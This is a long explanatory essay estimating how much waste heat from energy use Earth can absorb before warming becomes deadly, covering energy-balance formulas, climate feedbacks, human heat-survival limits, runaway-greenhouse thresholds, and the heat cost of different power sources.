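In *The effect of solar radiation variations on the climate of the Earth*, the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko (1969) argued that a drop in sunlight of only 1 to 1.5% could spread ice sheets into temperate latitudes. He also noted that all the energy people use turns into heat. Citing his own 1961 calculation, he wrote that at the growth rates of the time, this heat would become comparable to the energy arriving from the Sun in less than two hundred years. Because a small fraction of that heat would be enough to affect the ice, he expected heat from energy use to rule out a new glaciation fairly soon and to threaten the polar ice instead.

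*Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (von Hoerner, 1975) is the first of these early accounts to give an explicit limit in watts. Von Hoerner, a radio astronomer, examined whether emigration to other planets could relieve population growth and concluded that it could not. He judged that Earth could not warm by more than about 1 °C without severe changes in sea level, cloud and rainfall. One degree is about 0.3% of Earth's absolute temperature, so by the fourth-power law Earth would radiate 1.2% more energy. He therefore set the limit at 1.2% of the 174 PW of sunlight that reaches Earth, or 2.1 PW, which was 317 times the world's energy use at the time.

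His figure is too high for the warming he chose, because Earth reflects about 30% of that sunlight and never has to radiate it away. The corrected figure is about 1.5 PW. His date was further off, because he assumed energy use would grow 7% a year, the rate in Western countries, and reach the limit in 82 years. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put the actual world average from 1964 to 2024 at 2.1% a year. Energy use has therefore only about tripled since he wrote, and his 2.1 PW is still about a hundred times today's level.

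### The energy-balance formula

Balbi and Lingam (2025) developed the modern form of the calculation in *Waste Heat and Habitability* to find how long a technological species on any Earth-like planet could keep increasing its energy use. Their short derivation starts from the balance between heat gained and heat radiated.

Let S be the solar constant, the power of the sunlight falling on each square metre that faces the Sun, about 1,361 watts. Let A be the albedo, the share of sunlight that the planet reflects, about 0.3 for Earth. Earth intercepts sunlight over a disc but has the surface of a sphere, which is four times as large, so the average square metre of surface absorbs

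(1 − A)S/4 ≈ 238 W/m2

Let T0 be the average surface temperature before anybody adds heat. The surface radiates σT0^4, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, but greenhouse gases and clouds let only part of this reach space. Call that part e (it is about 0.61 for Earth). When the planet is in balance,

eσT0^4 = (1 − A)S/4

Now let machines release waste heat Q on each square metre, averaged over the whole surface. The planet warms by dT, until

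eσ(T0 + dT)^4 = (1 − A)S/4 + Q

Dividing this equation by the one before removes e and σ. Taking the fourth root and subtracting 1 then gives

dT/T0 = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

The left side is the warming as a share of the original temperature, and 4Q/((1 − A)S) on the right is the waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight. The formula's weak point is that e cancels only if the atmosphere keeps letting through the same share of infrared however warm it gets.

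Humanity's current energy use of 20 TW, spread over Earth's surface area of 510 million square kilometres, comes to 0.04 W/m2. That causes about 0.01 K of warming, which is too small to notice in a global average. Balbi and Lingam compare it with the 2.7 W/m2 that greenhouse gases from human activity now add, about 70 times as much. Waste heat would add as much heat as those gases do now at about 1.4 PW.

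A petawatt of waste heat spread over Earth's surface is about 2 W/m2, or 0.8% of absorbed sunlight, and warms the surface by 0.6 K. Ten petawatts come to about 20 W/m2 and 5.8 K. At 90 PW, machines would release three quarters as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, and the formula gives about 43 K of warming, which would bring the average surface temperature to about 58 °C.

For small amounts of heat, the formula is approximately linear, dT ≈ T0Q/((1 − A)S), or 0.3 K for each W/m2 and 0.6 K for each petawatt. This approximation is almost exact at 1 PW and 3% too high at 10 PW. At 90 PW it gives 53 K, a quarter too high, because it ignores how steeply radiation rises with temperature. The linear estimate would be conservative if the atmosphere did not introduce a much larger error in the other direction.

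### How warming weakens the planet's cooling

If the atmosphere didn't change, as in the formula, Earth would send 3.3 W/m2 more infrared to space for each degree the surface warms. In reality, warmer air holds about 7% more water vapour per degree, and this greenhouse gas keeps some of the extra infrared from escaping. Melting snow and ice also expose darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Climatologists call such effects feedbacks.

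Budyko's paper gives two estimates of warming with feedbacks included. He fitted a formula to monthly outgoing radiation at 260 stations and calculated that 1% more sunlight would warm Earth by 1.5 °C. A model by Manabe and Wetherald gave 1.2 °C. The formula without feedbacks gives only 0.7 °C. A petawatt equals 0.8% of absorbed sunlight, so the two estimates with feedbacks imply a warming of 1.0 to 1.2 K at 1 PW.

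Current estimates of the warming are somewhat higher. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps a little under 4 W/m2, and climate scientists' usual central estimate of the eventual warming is 3 K. Earth therefore sheds about 1.3 W/m2 more heat per degree of warming, well under half of what the simple formula assumes, so 1 PW would cause about 1.5 K of warming. The likely range for a doubling of carbon dioxide is about 2.5 to 4 K, which corresponds to 1.25 to 2 K for 1 PW. Balbi and Lingam warn that their formula underestimates warming.

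This gives a second rule of thumb, 1.5 K of warming per petawatt, which is more accurate than 0.6 K per petawatt for the first few petawatts. It cannot hold much beyond that because it assumes that each degree of warming always increases the infrared Earth emits to space by 1.3 W/m2. The amount of water vapour in the air about doubles with every 10 K of warming, and the more vapour there is, the less each additional degree increases those emissions. The rule predicts 15 K of warming at ten petawatts, but the true figure is probably higher.

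These are all temperatures at which Earth would eventually settle. The oceans delay the warming because the water has to heat up too. Warming the top 100 metres of the sea by 1 K takes about 1.4 × 10^23 joules, which a 10 PW economy would release in under six months. The deep ocean would take centuries to catch up, but the surface, where people live, would get most of its warming within a decade or two.

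### A check against climate simulations

Few researchers have put waste heat into a full climate model. UCAR's page lists experiments that W. M. Washington published in 1972, and Flanner studied the question in 2009. Flanner and colleagues took each country's energy use by source and distributed it within the country by population density, reasoning that people use most energy near where they live. They added rough daily and seasonal cycles and released all the heat into the lowest layer of the model's atmosphere.

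In 2005, waste heat averaged an estimated 0.028 W/m2 globally, but 0.39 W/m2 over the continental United States and 0.68 W/m2 over western Europe. Other estimates are 2.1 W/m2 for Japan and 4.2 W/m2 for the Netherlands. According to UCAR, waste heat has about 1% of the effect of greenhouse gases globally, but up to 40% of the local effect of carbon dioxide over the United States and western Europe.

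When the model ran until the climate settled, neither the heat of 2005 nor the 0.06 W/m2 that Flanner and colleagues projected for 2040 detectably changed the climate at continental scale. One scenario for 2100, with a global average of 0.19 W/m2 (close to 100 TW), warmed continents by 0.4 to 0.9 °C. In grid cells that already emitted more than 3 W/m2, however, today's heat significantly warmed the air and deepened the layer of air that mixes with the ground. *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* also reports that the deeper layer keeps particles aloft slightly longer.

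Balbi and Lingam tested their formula against these simulations. It gave a warming of 0.36 K, where the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. The result is encouraging, but the test is loose because the simulated warming is for a region and the formula describes a whole planet. Wind carries heat out of a warm region, which should make the simulated warming smaller than the formula's. It was larger, as one would expect if feedbacks added to the warming, but two opposite errors can also produce good agreement by luck. We also can't infer from half a degree of warming how a climate would behave at 6 or 12 K.

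Global averages can also hide the effects of concentrated waste heat. The 15.8 TW that people used in 2006 was only about 0.3% of the heat that winds and ocean currents carry towards the poles, but it was released in a few populated regions. In *Energy consumption and the unexplained winter warming*, Zhang, Cai and Hu (2013) argue that this could disturb the normal circulation of the atmosphere and change temperatures far away. An industrial build-out would be at least as concentrated. For example, 100 TW of machinery in the continental United States would give off about 12 W/m2 there, roughly 30 times the 2005 level, while adding only 0.2 W/m2 to the global average. The heat could therefore harm people nearby long before it became a problem for the whole planet.

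### How much heat people can survive

The best-known limit on human survival uses wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in a wet cloth. Evaporation cools the cloth less when the air is humid, so the reading shows how far sweating can cool a person. A body at rest produces about 100 watts of heat and has a core temperature near 37 °C. To shed that heat, the skin has to stay at about 35 °C or below. Once the wet-bulb temperature reaches 35 °C, sweat can no longer keep the skin that cool, and the core begins to heat up.

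Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber proposed in 2010 that six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C would kill. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* recounts that they used a simplified climate model and found that somewhere on Earth would pass this threshold every year once the global average had risen by 5 to 7 °C. Later work with more complete models lowered this to 3 to 4 °C for parts of the Persian Gulf and South Asia. Balbi and Lingam use another of Sherwood and Huber's figures, 12 K, which is about the amount of warming at which the two expected such conditions to reach most of the places where people now live.

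Physiologists have since found that many people would be in danger at wet-bulb temperatures well below 35 °C. In climate chambers, researchers raise the heat or humidity in steps while a volunteer rests or moves about lightly, and watch for the point at which a steady core temperature starts to climb. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* reviews such experiments and reports that this happens at wet-bulb temperatures of around 30 to 31 °C under some protocols. These results are compatible with Sherwood and Huber's ideal case, because the volunteers wore clothes, moved a little and had ordinary indoor air around them, all of which make cooling harder. *Heat stress vulnerability and critical environmental limits for older adults* compared older and younger volunteers doing minimal activity and found significantly different limits in every condition tested.

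Chamber experiments must stop before anyone dies, so estimates of lethal heat limits come from models of the body. Vanos and colleagues (2023), in *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat*, calculated that in shade and very humid air, the six-hour limit is only about 1 °C below the traditional wet-bulb limit of 35 °C. The limit is much lower in very hot, dry air, because people cannot sweat fast enough to benefit fully from the dryness. In air above 40 °C with humidity below 25%, it falls to wet-bulb temperatures of 25.8 to 31.3 °C for young adults and 21.9 to 27.8 °C for older adults. At 10% humidity, an older person in the shade would not survive six hours at air temperatures above 46.4 °C, whereas the 35 °C rule implies that anyone could endure 60 °C.

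To live in a place, people must be able to do more than survive at rest. *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity* estimates the conditions in which people doing minimal daily activity, which produces about 155 watts of body heat, could keep their core temperature below 38 °C for six hours. In simulations, the limit fell from a wet-bulb temperature of 33.3 °C in warm, humid air to 20.9 °C in the hottest dry air. At air temperatures of 50 °C or more, the simulated people could not stay below 38 °C for six hours at any humidity.

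The hottest regions pass a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C at 3 to 4 K of global warming. Old people and anyone who has to work outdoors have limits several degrees lower, which would be reached after less warming. How much less depends on the local mix of heat and humidity.

Feedbacks reduce the power needed to produce a given warming. Warming of 12 K takes about 22 PW without feedbacks but 8 PW with them, at 1.5 K per petawatt. With feedbacks, the 5 to 7 K at which Sherwood and Huber found the first yearly breaches takes about 3.3 to 4.7 PW. The 3 to 4 K in later models takes only 2 to 2.7 PW, close to von Hoerner's limit, which he calculated for a much smaller warming without feedbacks.

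Greenhouse gases have already warmed Earth by more than 1 K, which leaves less room for waste heat because the thresholds depend on total warming. If the hottest regions become deadly at 3 K of warming and other causes supply 1 K, waste heat has to supply only the other 2 K, which takes about 1.3 PW.

These limits apply to people without artificial cooling. People in an air-conditioned building can survive almost any outdoor temperature while the power lasts, but if they had to live this way they would depend on whoever ran the power stations. Air conditioners also release the heat they remove, plus the heat from the electricity they use, into the street. Flanner and colleagues mention the resulting loop, in which warmer air leads to more air conditioning and so to still warmer air. This loop matters more for cities than for the planet as a whole.

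### When other species would fail

Balbi and Lingam also take a threshold of about 6 K from Giovanni Strona and Corey Bradshaw, who simulated the warming of food webs on imaginary planets. When warming killed a species, the animals that depended on it died too, and at around 6 K these losses wiped out most of the simulated life. Waste heat would cause 6 K of warming at about 10 PW under the simple formula, or at 4 PW under the rule with feedbacks.

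This threshold is less certain than the ones for people. Physiologists can test in a chamber when a body stops keeping cool, but nobody can run a comparable experiment on a planet's food webs. Saban and Wiens found no rise in extinctions from climate change, but they studied two centuries with little more than 1 K of warming, so their result does not contradict the threshold. Even a partial collapse on this scale would affect people through crops and fisheries, and it could do so at a level of power use well below the one at which heat itself would kill most of them.

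### Where the climate stops having a stable temperature

In the extreme, water vapour feedback can cancel all of the extra cooling a planet gains as it warms. The air holds so much vapour that it blocks infrared at every wavelength, and only the upper atmosphere can radiate to space. The temperature there hardly depends on the surface temperature, so the radiation cannot exceed about 282 W/m2. A planet that takes in more than this enters a runaway greenhouse, warming until its oceans have boiled away and its surface is hot enough to glow.

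Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013), in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, used a three-dimensional climate model to simulate Earth under increasing sunlight. The model had no stable temperature once average sunlight at the top of the atmosphere exceeded about 375 W/m2, compared with 341 W/m2 today. Older models that treated the atmosphere as a single column had put the threshold lower because they assumed that the air is saturated with vapour everywhere. In three dimensions, air that rises in the tropics loses its water and sinks over the subtropics dry, and these dry regions emit more infrared than a saturated atmosphere can. Clouds added to the warming because they formed at higher altitudes as the planet warmed, where they trapped more heat than they kept out by reflecting sunlight. Even below the threshold, land surface temperatures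 could approach 100 °C, while the sea stayed much cooler.

The model became unstable at 34 W/m2 of extra sunlight. Converting that threshold to waste heat means subtracting the sunlight Earth would reflect, because it cannot reflect heat that machines release at the surface. If Earth still reflected 30%, it would absorb 24 W/m2 more, which equals about 12 PW of waste heat. The 282 W/m2 ceiling gives a higher estimate. Earth now absorbs 238 W/m2, which leaves 44 W/m2, or about 22 PW. This estimate assumes that Earth keeps reflecting as much sunlight as it does now, but Leconte and colleagues found that the surface darkens as ice and snow disappear, so a threshold nearer 12 PW looks more likely. Both figures come from one model and assume that the machines' heat spreads around the planet much as sunlight does.

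The energy-balance formula gives 7 K of warming at 12 PW and 43 K at 90 PW. It is no longer useful at 90 PW, where Earth's temperature in the climate model never stabilizes.

Some researchers expect Earth to start losing its water before a runaway greenhouse begins, in a state they call a moist greenhouse. Water vapour reaches the stratosphere, sunlight splits it, the hydrogen escapes to space, and the oceans slowly disappear. Balbi and Lingam put the threshold at an average surface temperature of about 330 K, or 42 K of warming, which is why their approach gives a limit of about 90 PW. Simulations by Leconte and colleagues tend to rule this out, because the simulated stratosphere stayed too cold and dry for water to escape quickly. The dispute hardly matters for people, since either process would take a very long time and the heat on land would kill them within the first decades. Boiling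 the oceans needs about 3.5 × 10^27 joules, which a surplus of 10 PW would take around 11,000 years to supply.

Nachtrieb and Smith chose a still higher threshold, the "Kelvin Limit", which is the energy use that would heat Earth's surface to 373 K, the boiling point of water. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their paper, notes that Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before that. It gives a coefficient of about 10 in their growth equation, which corresponds to roughly 22,000 times today's energy use, or 440 PW. The energy-balance formula reaches 373 K at half that power. The difference would arise from starting at about 255 K, Earth's temperature as inferred from its infrared emission to space, instead of the 288 K at its surface. Neither power figure allows for a runaway greenhouse, which would set in at a few per cent of either.

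### The heat limit as a range

Published or implied limits range from von Hoerner's 2 PW to Nachtrieb and Smith's 440 PW. Most of that spread comes from the choice of threshold, and some from leaving out feedbacks. The highest thresholds describe when Earth would lose its oceans and have no practical meaning for people.

Waste heat could begin to cause deaths on a very large scale at around 2 PW, when heat in the Persian Gulf and parts of South Asia would start to exceed what a healthy body can survive. Among older people, such deaths could begin at lower energy use. At 3 or 4 K of warming, people could still move to higher latitudes or into the mountains, if others let them in. These refuges would shrink quickly from about 8 PW, where most places that people now inhabit would be past the survival limit, and disappear if the climate ran away at somewhere above 12 PW. Ending human life would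 therefore take an economy using about 10 PW, some 500 times today's energy use, while making much of the world unsafe would take about a fifth of that.

| Power | Multiple of today's use | Warming, simple formula | Warming with feedbacks | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW | 1 | 0.01 K | 0.03 K | Nothing noticeable globally, some warming in dense regions |
| 1 PW | 50 | 0.6 K | about 1.5 K | Roughly a repeat of the greenhouse warming so far, on top of it |
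| 2 to 2.7 PW | 100 to 135 | 1.2 to 1.6 K | 3 to 4 K | Parts of the Persian Gulf and South Asia pass a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C |
| 4 PW | 200 | 2.3 K | about 6 K | Food webs may collapse, on Strona and Bradshaw's simulations |
| 8 PW | 400 | 4.6 K | about 12 K | Most places where people now live pass 35 °C |
| 10 PW | 500 | 5.8 K | 15 K or more | Few refuges remain without artificial cooling |
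| 12 to 22 PW | 600 to 1,100 | 7 to 12 K | no stable temperature | Runaway greenhouse begins, on Leconte and colleagues' model |
| 90 PW | 4,500 | 43 K | no stable temperature | Balbi and Lingam's moist greenhouse threshold |
| 220 to 440 PW | 11,000 to 22,000 | 85 K or more | no stable temperature | Nachtrieb and Smith's boiling point |

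## Does the heat limit depend on the power source, and could it be raised?

The limit of roughly 2 to 10 PW applies to heat, but an automated economy would mostly use electricity. How much electricity it could use before reaching the limit depends on the power source. Each watt of electricity adds about three watts of heat if it comes from a nuclear plant, about one if it comes from solar panels in a bright desert, and almost none if it comes from wind turbines.

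### Fuels that add new heat

Most power stations that burn fuel or split uranium boil water and drive turbines with the steam. Cowern and Ahn (2008), in *Thermal emissions and climate change*, assumed that such plants turn 35 to 50% of the fuel's energy into electricity. At 35%, generating one watt of electricity releases 2.9 watts of heat in total, 1.9 at the plant and 1 where the electricity is used. At 50%, the total is 2 watts. Most nuclear plants today convert about a third of the fuel's energy, so their total is about 3 watts.

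Better engineering can lower this figure to 1 but no further. The same minimum applies to fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. No fusion plant sells electricity yet, and most designs would also boil water. Some would convert the energy of charged particles directly into electricity, which might be more efficient, but all the electricity they delivered would still add new heat to Earth.

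Cowern and Ahn calculated the effect of waste heat if energy use grows by only 1% a year and the world moves to nuclear plants, or to fossil plants that capture their carbon dioxide. In climate projections of the time, heating from human activity peaked around 2050 and then fell. With waste heat included, it stayed near 3 W/m2 for about a century, enough for an eventual 3 to 4 °C of warming, and then rose again. Waste heat is therefore a problem even with slow growth, but it takes a century or more to appear.

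### Why carbon dioxide comes first for fossil fuel

A coal fire releases its heat once, but the carbon dioxide it produces traps heat for as long as it stays in the air. Within two months, the carbon dioxide has trapped more heat than the fire released, and over its whole time in the air it traps more than 100,000 times as much, according to *Time scales and ratios of climate forcing* (Zhang and Caldeira, 2015).

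A power station that burns fuel at a steady rate gives off the same heat every day, while its carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere. In Scientific American's *Burning Coal Is Hot, the Global Warming Produced Is Even Hotter*, Caldeira says that within three to five months, depending on the type of plant, the carbon dioxide is heating the planet more than the burning fuel is.

Carbon dioxide would therefore limit an economy that grew on fossil fuel long before waste heat did. If the economy burned fuel at 100 TW, five times today's total energy use, the heat would warm Earth by about 0.15 K. The carbon dioxide, at today's average emissions per unit of fuel energy, would add about 1 K every decade. Fuel would also run short. Current reserves of coal, oil and gas hold enough energy to supply 1 PW for little more than a year. The ground contains more coal than that, but burning it at 1 PW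 would raise the carbon dioxide in the air by about two-thirds in the first year.

Capturing the carbon dioxide removes most of this problem, but the heat remains. Capture also uses energy, so a plant that captures its carbon gives off more heat for each watt of electricity it sells.

### Would nuclear fuel last to petawatt scale?

How long uranium would last depends on the type of fission reactor. Ordinary reactors split less than 1% of mined uranium. At 1 PW of heat, they would need about 60 million tonnes of it a year, so the roughly 8 million tonnes in known deposits would last about seven weeks. Breeder reactors convert most of the remaining uranium into fuel as they run, and could make the same deposits last about 20 years. The sea holds roughly 4.5 billion tonnes of uranium, which nobody extracts commercially. In breeders, it would last around 11,000 years at 1 PW and 1,100 years at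 10 PW.

Fusion has even more fuel. The easiest reaction joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and reactors would have to make the tritium from lithium. Known lithium deposits on land could support 1 PW for some decades, and the sea contains thousands of times as much lithium. Fusing deuterium alone is harder but would need no lithium. Fusing all the deuterium in the sea could supply 10 PW for about 50 million years, and would release enough heat to boil the oceans several thousand times.

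An economy running on fusion, or on breeder reactors fueled with uranium from seawater, could reach the heat limit without running out of fuel or adding large amounts of carbon dioxide to the air.

### Wind, water and sunlight

Wind turbines, dams and tidal turbines take energy that friction would have turned into heat anyway, so *Waste Heat and Habitability* assigns them no direct heating, though it notes that they could alter the climate in other ways. Supply limits them instead. The atmosphere turns only about 1 PW of sunlight into wind, much of it far above the ground, and turbines that took a large share would slow the wind they depend on. Tides dissipate less than 4 TW in total. These sources might power an economy larger than today's, but not one that uses several petawatts.

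Solar panels use sunlight that would reach Earth anyway, but they are usually darker than the ground they cover, so Earth absorbs some light it would have reflected.

Balbi and Lingam calculate this extra heat as follows. As in their energy-balance formula, S/4 is the average sunlight per square metre and A is the planet's albedo. Now cover a share f of the surface with panels of albedo As. The covered part used to absorb (S/4)f(1 − A) and now absorbs (S/4)f(1 − As). The difference is the extra heat:

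Q = (S/4)f(A − As)

The power that the panels capture is all the light they absorb:

P = (S/4)f(1 − As)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes S and f:

Q = ((A − As)/(1 − As))P

With A = 0.3 and As = 0.05, the extra heat is 0.25/0.95, or about 26%, of the captured power.

That would be the whole story for a perfect panel. A real one turns only part of the light into electricity, and Balbi and Lingam accordingly describe their result as a lower bound. If a panel converts a share n of the sunlight that falls on it, the electricity is E = n(S/4)f, and so

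Q/E = (A − As)/n

At n = 0.25, this is 0.25/0.25 = 1, so each watt of electricity comes with about one watt of extra heat, a third of the figure for a nuclear plant. Using the electricity adds no further heat, because its energy is part of the sunlight that the panel absorbed. In Cowern and Ahn's version of the equation, sending the power elsewhere moves the heat without changing the total.

A value of 0.3 for A doesn't suit every site, because most of Earth's reflection comes from clouds above the panels, and A should be the reflectivity of the ground they cover. Cowern and Ahn give 0.25 to 0.45 for hot, flat desert, so 0.3 is a fair figure there. Farmland reflects about 20% of sunlight, which lowers the extra heat to 0.6 watts per watt of electricity. Open sea reflects only about 6%, so panels floating on it would add almost no extra heat.

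Heat also limits solar power on the ground. In a rough research note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimated that Earth-based solar could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold. From today's 20 TW, that comes to 60 PW, about half the sunlight Earth absorbs. Even with perfect panels, Balbi and Lingam's formula gives 16 PW of extra heat at that scale, which is above the lower estimate for a runaway greenhouse. Heat would therefore stop the expansion well short of 3,000-fold, unless a lack of land for the panels stopped it first.

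### What large solar farms do to the ground

Measurements at real solar farms mostly show less darkening than the formula assumes. *A global assessment of the effects of solar farms* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used satellite data to compare 116 farms, each larger than 400 hectares, with a ring of land around each one. The comparison covered the two years before construction and the two years after, so that changes in the weather would cancel out. Albedo fell by 0.016 on average, with drops of 0.010 on cropland, 0.014 on grassland and 0.025 on barren land. The largest drop was 0.088, at a farm in the Arabian desert. Another satellite study, *Small reduction in land surface albedo due to solar panel expansion worldwide*, found a median drop of 0.0128 and reported that climate models of solar farming usually assume a much larger one.

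These numbers are much smaller than the 0.25 in the calculation above, but they are averages over whole farms, including the gaps between rows of panels, and a farm makes much less electricity per square metre than a panel does. Suppose a farm receives 220 watts of sunlight per square metre and produces 10 watts of electricity, both averaged over day and night. A drop of 0.016 then adds 3.5 watts of heat, or about 0.35 watts for each watt of electricity. The same calculation gives 0.55 watts for the barren sites and nearly 2 for the Arabian farm. One watt of heat per watt of electricity is therefore a reasonable figure for bright desert but too high for most of the places where people have built solar farms so far. The satellite data may also understate the darkening, because the albedo pixels are 500 metres wide and some straddle the edge of a farm.

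Temperatures at a solar farm are a poor guide to its effect on the planet. Xu and colleagues cite field measurements in the Gobi Desert, where panels lowered the albedo by 0.14, from 0.23, and the daytime air was 0.8 K cooler in summer. But in arid parts of California, a solar farm raised the daytime air temperature by as much as 3 K. Xu and colleagues' own satellite data show that the land surface cooled by an average of 0.49 K by day and 0.21 K by night, although the farms absorbed more sunlight. The surface can cool because part of the energy leaves as electricity and warms some other place.

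Today the carbon emissions that solar power avoids far outweigh the warming caused by panels darkening the land. *Small reduction in land surface albedo due to solar panel expansion worldwide* reports that avoided emissions offset this warming within a year at most solar farms. The offset takes longer as the grid becomes cleaner. For rooftop panels on a grid that emits only 30 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, *Assessing the dual radiative consequences of urban PV integration* (2025) estimates that it takes 623 days. In an economy that had already given up fossil fuel, there would be no emissions left to avoid, so nothing would offset the heat from the panels.

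Models of much larger solar farms suggest that the location of the heat matters as well as the amount. *Climate model shows large-scale wind and solar farms in the Sahara* simulates covering the desert with such farms. The darker, rougher surface warmed the region and more than doubled its rainfall, especially in the Sahel, the dry belt along the desert's southern edge. The rain led to more plant growth, which increased the rain further. In *Impacts of Large-Scale Sahara Solar Farms on Global Climate and Vegetation Cover*, Lu and colleagues (2021) modeled the effects outside the Sahara. Rainfall shifted away from the Amazon, which suffered drought and lost forest, while the planet warmed and the Arctic lost sea ice.

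According to Western Sydney University's *Solar panels in Sahara could boost renewable energy*, the runs modelled panels covering 20% and 50% of the desert. Panels over a fifth of the Sahara would produce on the order of 100 TW, so these disturbances appear at around a hundredth of the power at which waste heat would end human life. The models leave out some important effects. For example, Saharan dust fertilises the Amazon and the Atlantic, and a greener desert would emit less of it.

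Solar panels could also reflect more sunlight. Silicon cannot use the longest infrared wavelengths, which carry about a fifth of sunlight's energy, and in most panels that energy becomes heat. Cowern and Ahn proposed putting a mirror behind the cell to reflect this light back out. In their idealised model, with 90% of the unusable light reflected, cells turned about 55 to 65% of the light they absorbed into electricity. Cells made from materials that use only the more energetic light ended up reflecting more sunlight than typical ground, so installing them would cool the planet. They would need more land for the same power, though, because they would convert less of the sunlight. A more modest option is a mirrored silicon panel with an albedo of about 0.2. At 25% efficiency, it would add 0.4 watts of heat per watt of electricity in a bright desert and roughly none on farmland.

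### Power from orbit

Satellites could collect sunlight that would have missed Earth and beam the power down as microwaves or laser light. *Waste Heat and Habitability* treats this power like any other external heat source because all of its energy is new to the planet. If an antenna on the ground converted 80% of a microwave beam into electricity, each watt delivered would add 1.25 watts of heat. A laser shining on panels that convert half its light would add 2 watts. Beamed power is therefore somewhat better than nuclear power for Earth's heat budget but no better than panels in a desert. A satellite from the startup Cowboy Space, launched in October 2026, is testing a laser for this purpose, according to Newcomer's *The New Space Race*.

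Mirrors in orbit would add more heat per watt of electricity. The FCC, the American communications regulator, has authorised Earendil-1, a test satellite from Reflect Orbital, which wants to direct sunlight at solar farms to extend their working hours. Panels that absorb 95% of this extra light and convert 25% of the total to electricity would produce 3.8 watts of heat per watt of electricity, and any light that missed the panels would add more.

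| Source | Extra heat per watt of electricity | Electricity for each petawatt of heat | What may limit it before heat does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal or gas | 2 to 3 W | 0.3 to 0.5 PW | Carbon dioxide, then fuel |
| Fission | about 3 W | 0.3 PW | Uranium, unless breeders use seawater |
| Fusion | 2 to 3 W, at best 1 W | 0.3 to 0.5 PW, at best 1 PW | Nobody has built a working power plant |
| Wind, rivers, tides | about 0 | no heat limit | Supply |
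| Panels on bright desert | about 1 W | 1 PW | Land |
| Panels on farmland | about 0.6 W | 1.7 PW | Land |
| Power beamed from orbit | 1.2 to 2 W | 0.5 to 0.8 PW | Launch |
| Orbital mirrors lighting panels | about 4 W | 0.3 PW | Launch |

The choice of power source can therefore change the amount of electricity available under the heat limit by a factor of three or more. This matters less if the economy doubles every year or two, because a factor of three is less than two doublings.

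### Reflecting sunlight

Reflecting another 0.8% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would cancel the average warming from 1 PW.

Reflecting more sunlight from the ground takes a lot of land. Whitening desert so that it reflects 90% of sunlight instead of 30% would send very roughly 110 W/m2 more back to space, after losses in the air. Cancelling 1 PW of heat would take about 9 million square kilometres, nearly the whole Sahara. Cowern and Ahn estimated that offsetting the darkness of very efficient solar panels could take a whitened area only about a tenth of the collecting area. By their own equation, though, a square metre whitened in this way makes up for only about two square metres of black panel.

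A shade in space, between Earth and the Sun, would need an area of at least 1 million square kilometres to offset each petawatt of waste heat. Reflective particles in the upper atmosphere would be much cheaper. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put enough sulphur there to cool the planet by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. Offsetting 1 PW would mean maintaining roughly two-thirds of Pinatubo's peak effect for as long as the machines ran.

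Crop losses depend on how much sunlight is blocked. Where light limits growth, 0.8% less sunlight might cut yields by up to 0.8%, though the loss would probably be smaller because particles scatter light onto the lower leaves. Offsetting 10 PW of waste heat would require an 8% cut in sunlight. A 10% cut would offset about 12 PW, which would roughly double the power at which runaway warming begins. Offsetting 90 PW would require blocking three-quarters of the sunlight Earth now absorbs, and outdoor farming would end long before that point.

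A sunshade would also offset the heat unevenly. Machines give off heat day and night where they are built, whereas sunlight is strongest at noon and in the tropics. Even with the global average unchanged, industrial regions would be hotter than before and some other regions cooler. The particles also fall out of the upper atmosphere within a year or two, so somebody would have to keep replacing them. If the replacement stopped while the machines kept running, much of the warming the particles had held back would arrive within a decade or two, so people would depend on whoever ran the sunshade.

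The deep sea could store waste heat temporarily. Ocean thermal plants, which exist only as small demonstrations, generate electricity from the temperature difference between warm surface water and cold deep water, and move heat downwards as they do so. Cowern and Ahn assumed an efficiency of 6%, at which each watt of electricity takes about 17 watts of heat from the surface. Of these, 16 stay in the deep and 1 returns when the electricity is used. About 65 TW of such plants could therefore move 1 PW of heat into the deep sea. This would warm the ocean as a whole by about 0.6 K per century, and moving 10 PW would warm it by 6 K per century. The temperature difference that drives the plants would shrink at the same time. Storing heat this way would postpone the warming, perhaps for a long time at 1 PW, but would not raise the amount of power Earth can radiate away.

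### Moving industry off Earth

Heat that machines release far from Earth does not count against Earth's heat budget. Davidson and colleagues estimate that solar power in space could provide about a billion times more energy than Earth-based solar. Several companies are trying to start with computing, because computers in space can send data back by radio and there is no heavy product to bring back.

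In January 2026 SpaceX applied to operate up to one million data-centre satellites. The FCC (2026) notice on the plan quotes the company's aim of a civilisation "that can harness the Sun's full power". SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) argues that orbit offers abundant solar energy and cooling by radiation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026), the FCC approved the plan in November over objections from Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. The concerns included collisions and satellites that fail to burn up safely.

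Cooling is a large part of engineering a computing satellite, because a satellite, like Earth, can lose heat only by radiating it. *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) gives a figure of about 13,000 square feet (1,200 square metres) of radiator per megawatt of computing. A hotter radiator can be much smaller, because the heat radiated per unit area rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature.

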